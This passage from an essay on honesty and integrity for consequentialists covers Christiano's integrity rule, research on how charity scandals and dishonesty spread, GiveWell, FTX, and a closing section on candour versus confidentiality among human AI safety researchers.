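Hare's reply is weaker where the gain is huge. According to *Two-level utilitarianism* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Hare called for critical thinking when principles conflict and when a case is so unusual that the principles may not fit it. A chance to raise $1 million with an undetectable lie is unusual, so the fundraiser may start calculating exactly when he is most tempted. The wiki also reports the objection that people who regard their principles as useful guidelines will be less committed to them.

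### Choosing as if everyone knew

In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a rule that deals with secrecy more directly. He compares the consequences of his options as any consequentialist would, but pretends that choosing an option causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who chooses it. A fundraiser who follows this rule has to imagine that donors know he lies when he can't be caught, so they would ignore his figures and the lie would raise nothing. The rule also blocks most lies with very large benefits, because those benefits depend on the lie being believed.

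Christiano defends the pretence by arguing that other people's expectations come from their experience of him and of people like him, his reputation, their reasoning about what he would do, and their reading of his character. He thinks almost all of these give him reasons to act with integrity, and that their combined effect is close to the one he imagines. Part of this argument relies on an unusual decision theory, which counts the link between his choice and other people's predictions of it even where the choice doesn't cause the predictions. A commenter objected that consequentialists should care about the actual effects of their actions. For someone who accepts that objection, the rule sometimes means giving up a benefit to avoid a harm that wouldn't occur.

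Christiano also argued that cheating is rarely as safe in practice as it looks. If the chance of catching a cheat falls from 50 percent to 5 percent, he expects people to react about ten times as strongly when they catch one, because they need a larger penalty to deter hidden cheating, have less evidence about it, and think it reveals more about character. In the invented example, a lie with a 0.5 percent chance of discovery would cost each member $5,000 instead of $500 if it came out, so the expected cost per member would remain $25.

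This can't continue indefinitely. If each member raises only $20,000, nobody can lose more than that, so the expected cost falls once the chance of discovery drops below 0.125 percent. To react so precisely, people would need to know how likely the liar thought discovery was, and another commenter doubted that they do. The argument is strongest against someone who says "they probably won't find out" and weakest when discovery really is almost impossible.

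Christiano's rule permits some lies. He would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would itself reveal a secret. A commenter suggested also refusing to answer some harmless questions, so that a refusal reveals nothing. That seems a better policy for anyone who wants people to rely on their word.

Hoffman, in *Taking integrity literally*, raised the different objection that the rule gives too much power to whoever is watching. A person hiding Anne Frank's family would not want Nazi neighbours to know they were the kind of person who would do that. Christiano replied that he would only have to imagine the neighbours knowing that he would be subversive if he strongly disagreed with them. Hoffman answered that even this knowledge would be dangerous under such a regime, and that the neighbours' disappointment should have no moral weight. He preferred firm principles, including a distinction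 between cooperative and hostile dealings. The same criticism applies to considerateness when it means deferring to other people's wishes, whatever they are.

Six years later, Christiano still broadly endorsed his rule, but he had come to think that his earlier attempts to justify moral intuitions entirely by their consequences had involved some motivated reasoning.

### Becoming someone who doesn't lie

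Schubert and Caviola put more weight on character in *Virtues for Real-World Utilitarians*. They argue that harmful norm-breaking damages reputations and also leads people to take burdensome precautions against it. They therefore think utilitarians should adopt ordinary virtues such as honesty, trustworthiness and kindness, along with six that common sense underrates, including truth-seeking and collaborativeness. They set aside philosophers' extreme cases because people rarely encounter them.

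Because secret lies are rarely justified, a person who never considers lying will miss few good opportunities and avoid many bad ones that only looked good. This rarity doesn't show that a secret lie would be wrong when a justified case does arise. The forum post about the surgeons goes further and argues that Bob should try to acquire Andrew's aversion to murder, and that consequentialists should try to acquire aversions to other serious wrongs, in a way that they can't easily reverse. If the aversion disappears whenever the stakes are high enough, other people have little reason to rely on it.

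Commenters on the post asked how anyone could do this, since people can't simply decide to believe that lying is wrong in itself, and a consequentialist might find it easier to pretend. One commenter suggested that anger at being lied to may be hard to fake, which would make it weak evidence of a real aversion to lying. Friends and colleagues may notice such signs over the years, but a donor who has exchanged three emails with a fundraiser has to rely on figures that someone else can check.

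A successful fundraiser will occasionally refuse to tell a lie that would have done some good. Suppose he raises $5 million a year, and donors give 1 percent more because they trust his word. That extra $50,000 would make up for not telling five lies that would each have raised $10,000.

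## What evidence and experience show

The 1 percent in that example is invented, but researchers have tried to measure how much a charity's income depends on the reputation of other charities. Grant and Potoski (2013), in *Collective Reputations Affect Donations to Charities*, used ratings from Charity Navigator, an American website that rates charities from zero to four stars based on their tax returns. Each charity's page also lists similar charities and their stars. Grant and Potoski studied 3,120 charities between 1993 and 2008, and counted charities in the same state and field as peers. When the average published rating of a charity's peers rose or fell by one star, donations to that charity rose or fell by about 3.6 percent.

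They also worked out the ratings Charity Navigator would have given charities it had not yet rated. Donations to those charities did not respond to their peers' ratings. Donors apparently needed someone to tell them which charities belonged together and how good they were. This fits Tirole's point that a shared reputation depends on what outsiders know.

The estimate also bears on whether the harm grows with the size of the group. Suppose a charity with 20 peers, each raising $5 million a year, loses one star. The peers' average falls by a twentieth of a star, so each peer loses about $9,000, or $180,000 in total. With 100 peers, each loses $1,800, still $180,000 in total. This matches 80,000 Hours' view that in ordinary cases the two effects of a larger group, a smaller loss for each peer and more peers affected, cancel out. Star ratings mostly reflect routine finances, though, and a scandal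 may affect peers differently.

In six studies, Chou, Hsu and Myung (2022, *Once bitten, twice shy*) found that people who had recently seen someone betray a trust were less willing to trust a newcomer from the betrayer's group, even if the two shared little more than a name. The effect appeared in economic games and in real donations to charity, but did not extend to newcomers outside the group.

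Yet bad news about one charity can also help others. Xu (2022), in *Spillovers in the Charitable Market*, identified large shocks to charities' reputations from media coverage, and matched each charity to others with similarly worded mission statements. Donations to the similar charities rose after a negative shock. Donors seem to have switched to other charities working on the same cause.

These findings are compatible if a scandal makes people distrust charities that share the label, while the donors who leave move to charities that share the mission. A scandal at a malaria charity run by effective altruists could then hurt an effective altruist charity that works on something else, and help a malaria charity outside the movement. For a consequentialist, this makes the loss smaller, because if a donor moves $1,000 to another malaria charity that is nearly as effective, most of the good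 still gets done.

Spillovers between firms can be much larger. Bai, Gazze and Wang found in *Collective Reputation in Trade* that after a 2008 contamination scandal in the Chinese dairy industry, the export revenue of the contaminated firms fell by 84 percent relative to the national industrial trend. The effect on firms with clean products was 64 percent as large, which implies a fall of about 54 percent. But foreign milk buyers have strong reasons to avoid a whole country's firms, because a mistake may poison someone and they can easily buy from another country.

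Lower trust doesn't always mean fewer donors. Roberts, writing for the British research consultancy nfpSynergy, reported that only 47 percent of the public trusted charities in 2015, the lowest figure in its surveys. That year the press exposed a fundraising company that had targeted vulnerable people, and the charity Kids Company closed amid allegations of abuse and misuse of public money. Trust recovered, then fell again in 2018, when news broke of sexual misconduct by Oxfam staff in Haiti. Throughout, the number of people who gave to charity stayed steadier than trust did.

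### Do people judge charities more harshly than firms?

80,000 Hours claimed that people hold do-gooders to higher standards. Hornsey, Chapman and colleagues (2020) tested a version of this in *The Moral Disillusionment Model of Organizational Transgressions*, using three experiments with 1,372 participants. They described a fictitious online clothes shop to some participants as a charity and to others as a business. Participants rated their trust in the shop from 1 to 7, read about some misconduct, and then rated their trust again.

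In the first experiment, 330 usable participants learned that the chief executive had stolen $50,000. In the second, 539 learned that the chief executive and other directors had paid for sex in developing countries. Hornsey and his colleagues also varied the charity's cause in the second experiment.

| Misconduct | Organisation | Trust before | Trust after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Charity | 5.62 | 2.14 | 3.48 |
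| Fraud | Business | 4.78 | 2.13 | 2.65 |
| Paying for sex | Charity for women | 5.63 | 3.30 | 2.33 |
| Paying for sex | Charity for the environment | 5.69 | 3.61 | 2.08 |
| Paying for sex | Business | 4.88 | 3.30 | 1.58 |

After the fraud, trust in the charities fell further than trust in the businesses, but the charities had started with more trust, and people ended up trusting the two about equally. The effect was modest. Whether the shop was a charity explained about 8 percent of the variation in how far trust fell in the first experiment, and the type of organisation explained about 4 percent in the second.

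The environmental charity kept a little of its advantage, while the women's charity, whose directors had acted against its own mission, kept none. This difference may matter more to effective altruists, who ask donors to trust them because they are careful with evidence. If the same pattern holds for them, a false cost estimate would damage them more than it would damage a charity that had promised only to be kind.

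This evidence concerns a made-up shop and opinions people gave minutes after reading about it. In the second experiment, people's willingness to buy from the shop fell by statistically similar amounts whether or not it was a charity. Another study, *Expectancy violations after moral transgressions*, found that misconduct by nonprofits did not provoke significantly more vindictive online comments than misconduct by companies.

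People's higher expectations of nonprofits seem to extend to the individuals who work for them. In an experiment in *The Stereotype Rub-Off Effect* (Stiegert, Tauber and colleagues, 2020), people thought the same man was more moral when he worked for a nonprofit than when he worked for a company. A fundraiser may therefore have more trust to lose, because he starts with some that his colleagues earned.

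A reputation for unusual virtue can also make people disliked. Minson and Monin (2012), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked meat eaters what words they associated with vegetarians, and 47 percent offered negative ones. The words were more negative among people who expected vegetarians to look down on them. Outsiders may similarly take the standards of a community that tries to be exceptionally considerate as criticism of their own. But the resentment seems to come largely from expecting to be judged, and a fundraiser, for example, can give accurate figures without criticizing fundraisers who don't.

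### Does dishonesty spread?

Tench called dishonesty contagious. *Conforming with peers in honesty and cooperation* (Isler and Gächter, 2022) tested this on 815 people online. Each participant silently thought of a number from 0 to 9, saw a number chosen by a computer, and earned 50 cents for reporting that the two matched. Nobody could check whether the reports were true. Honest players would average four matches in 40 rounds, but these players reported an average of 10.8.

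Halfway through, 329 of them learned how many matches one randomly chosen peer had claimed. Those whose peer had claimed more than average claimed 0.66 more matches in the second half than in the first, while those whose peer had claimed fewer than average claimed 0.28 fewer. People who learned nothing about a peer claimed about the same number in both halves. Both effects were small by the usual standards of psychology, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

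Each extra match that a peer claimed led the participant to claim about 0.1 more. At that rate, dishonesty fades as it spreads, since one extra lie leads to a tenth of a lie from someone who sees it and a hundredth from someone who watches that person. For dishonesty to keep growing, each lie would have to reach more than ten people who all reacted that strongly. Colleagues who work together for years may influence one another more than strangers do, but someone who watches many colleagues may also take less notice of each. Communities would tip into being mostly honest or mostly dishonest, as Tench describes, only if dishonesty were more contagious than this experiment found.

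Whether people become more or less honest when they learn how much others lie depends on what they expected. Rauhut (2013), in *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, let people lie about their winnings and then told some of them how common lying was in their group. Those who had underestimated it lied more than twice as much as people who were told nothing, and those who had overestimated it lied less than half as much. In Isler and Gächter's experiment, 58 percent of those who saw a peer's record had expected more cheating than they found. A community that is more honest than its members think might become more honest still by telling them so.

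*Academic dishonesty and its relations to peer cheating and culture* (Zhao, Mao and colleagues, 2022) combined 38 studies with 24,181 students in schools and universities. It found a correlation of 0.37 between students' own cheating and how much they thought their peers cheated. That is larger than the effect in the online game, but it doesn't show that peers cause cheating, because students who cheat have a motive to believe that everyone does. Zhao and colleagues also removed 36 of their original 79 results as outliers, which makes the correlation look more settled than the underlying research is.

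Other experiments suggest what might stop the spread of dishonesty. In *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, Gross and De Dreu (2020) first measured how willing people were to obey arbitrary rules at a cost to themselves. Groups with at least one strong rule-follower cheated together less often. This supports Schubert's emphasis on following norms, and gives a single scrupulous member more influence than one would expect from the arithmetic of large groups. *Peer Effects in Unethical Behavior* (Pascual-Ezama, Dunfield and colleagues, 2015) found that people cheated less when they worked beside peers than alone, and that merely suspecting a peer of dishonesty did not change their behaviour.

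### The honesty pledge

Tench recommended that readers write and sign a personal commitment to be exceptionally honest, citing a 2012 study by Lisa Shu and four co-authors that has since failed to replicate. The study reported that people filled in tax and insurance forms more honestly if they signed a declaration at the top instead of the bottom. All five researchers later worked with Kristal, Whillans and colleagues on *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End*, which found no such effect in five related experiments or in a large, preregistered repeat of the 2012 study's first experiment.

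Data Colada, a blog where three behavioural scientists check published research, then showed that someone had fabricated the data in the paper's third study, a field experiment at a car insurer. The journal retracted the paper in 2021. Two years later the blog reported that a different person had tampered with the data in the first study.

Tench, writing in 2017, could not have known this. But even sound data would have supported the advice only weakly, because the experiments compared two places to sign a form and did not test whether a private pledge keeps anyone honest for years.

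The scandal also affects a well-known experiment on how cheating spreads. In *Contagion and differentiation in unethical behavior* (2009), an actor cheated openly by finishing a task impossibly fast. Participants cheated more if the actor seemed to belong to their own group, and less if he seemed to be an outsider. This result would fit the argument about communities very well. But two of the study's authors, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, also co-wrote the retracted paper, so the result needs independent confirmation before the argument relies heavily on it.

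### GiveWell and the charge of lying

Early in the history of effective altruism, critics exposed the founders of GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, for disguising their promotion of the charity. GiveWell published a full account and an apology, wrote to all its donors, and put the incident on a page of its website called "Our Mistakes". *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms* treats this response as an example of extraordinary honesty that limited the damage.

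GiveWell's 2007 promotion is weaker evidence of harm to a community, because it took place several years before effective altruism had a name and there was no movement to discredit. GiveWell went on to direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year to charities. Its recovery suggests that a young organisation can survive a serious lapse if it confesses fully, though nobody knows how much GiveWell would have raised with a clean record.

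In January 2017, four months before "Considering Considerateness" appeared, the blogger Sarah Constantin accused the effective altruism movement of dishonesty in a post called *EA Has A Lying Problem*. She argued that some prominent members weighed honesty against the movement's growth. Some readers replied that she had based a sweeping charge on a few people's informal online comments.

Both sides could be right. A handful of remarks can't show how often effective altruists lie, but Constantin's title shows how a reputation spreads, since she took the words of a few people as evidence about "EA". Members who had never seen those comments had to answer for them. Constantin was better informed than most donors, and she still judged the group by its prominent members.

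### The collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known donor in effective altruism and had said he meant to give away most of his fortune. A year later a New York jury convicted him of fraud, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. 80,000 Hours had expected this kind of scandal to hurt a community of any size.

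Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, surveyed effective altruists in December 2022. They had become less satisfied with the community, although most still viewed it favourably. Many had also lost trust in its leaders, but it is hard to tell why. They may have blamed the leaders for Bankman-Fried's conduct, which would be guilt by association, or for praising him and failing to notice what he was doing.

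FTX's collapse also removed a very large source of money. A project that closed in 2023 may have lost its grant from Bankman-Fried's foundation, lost other donors because of the scandal, or both. Further controversies followed within months, including press reports of sexual harassment in the community. Later figures on trust or donations therefore combine the effects of FTX's collapse with those of other events, and there is no comparable movement unaffected by the scandal to help separate them.

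The damage among the general public was limited because most people had never heard of effective altruism. The harm was probably greater among journalists, policymakers and potential recruits, who are harder to survey and whose opinions matter to the movement far out of proportion to their numbers.

FTX strongly illustrates how one member can hurt the rest, but it is a poor test of whether members should be *more* considerate than common sense requires. Common sense already forbids taking customers' money, and there would have been no fraud if everyone involved had shown ordinary honesty. The case therefore offers little evidence about what the community would gain from prompt replies or from cost estimates that spell out every uncertainty.

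### Candour and confidentiality in AI safety

Many effective altruists work on the risks of artificial intelligence, where people disagree about how bluntly to describe the danger. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people in the field, including those who work on policy, should say what they actually believe. In his experience, listeners take an alarming view more seriously when the speaker isn't embarrassed by it. This is testimony from someone with strong views, but it challenges the assumption that softening a message protects the speaker's reputation. A policymaker who later learns that an adviser privately feared much worse has reason to discount everything else the adviser said.

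Confidentiality makes candour harder. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks". The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

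Neither account mentions the 2017 paper, and applying its argument here extends it to a case about employment and secrecy. The definition of considerateness doesn't settle the matter, because those involved want different things. An employer wants staff to protect its information, an evaluator wants to know about weaknesses, and the public would presumably want to know about a serious danger.

The argument from reputation also supports both keeping secrets and revealing them. If safety researchers reveal what they promised to keep secret, AI companies may give later researchers less access. If researchers keep quiet about dangers, outsiders will have less reason to believe any safety researcher a company employs. Which harm is greater depends on what the three disclosed and what OpenAI had permitted, and the two sides disagree about that. Researchers could avoid some of the conflict by agreeing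 with an employer beforehand, in writing, on what they may tell an outside evaluator, and by letting the evaluator see the agreement.
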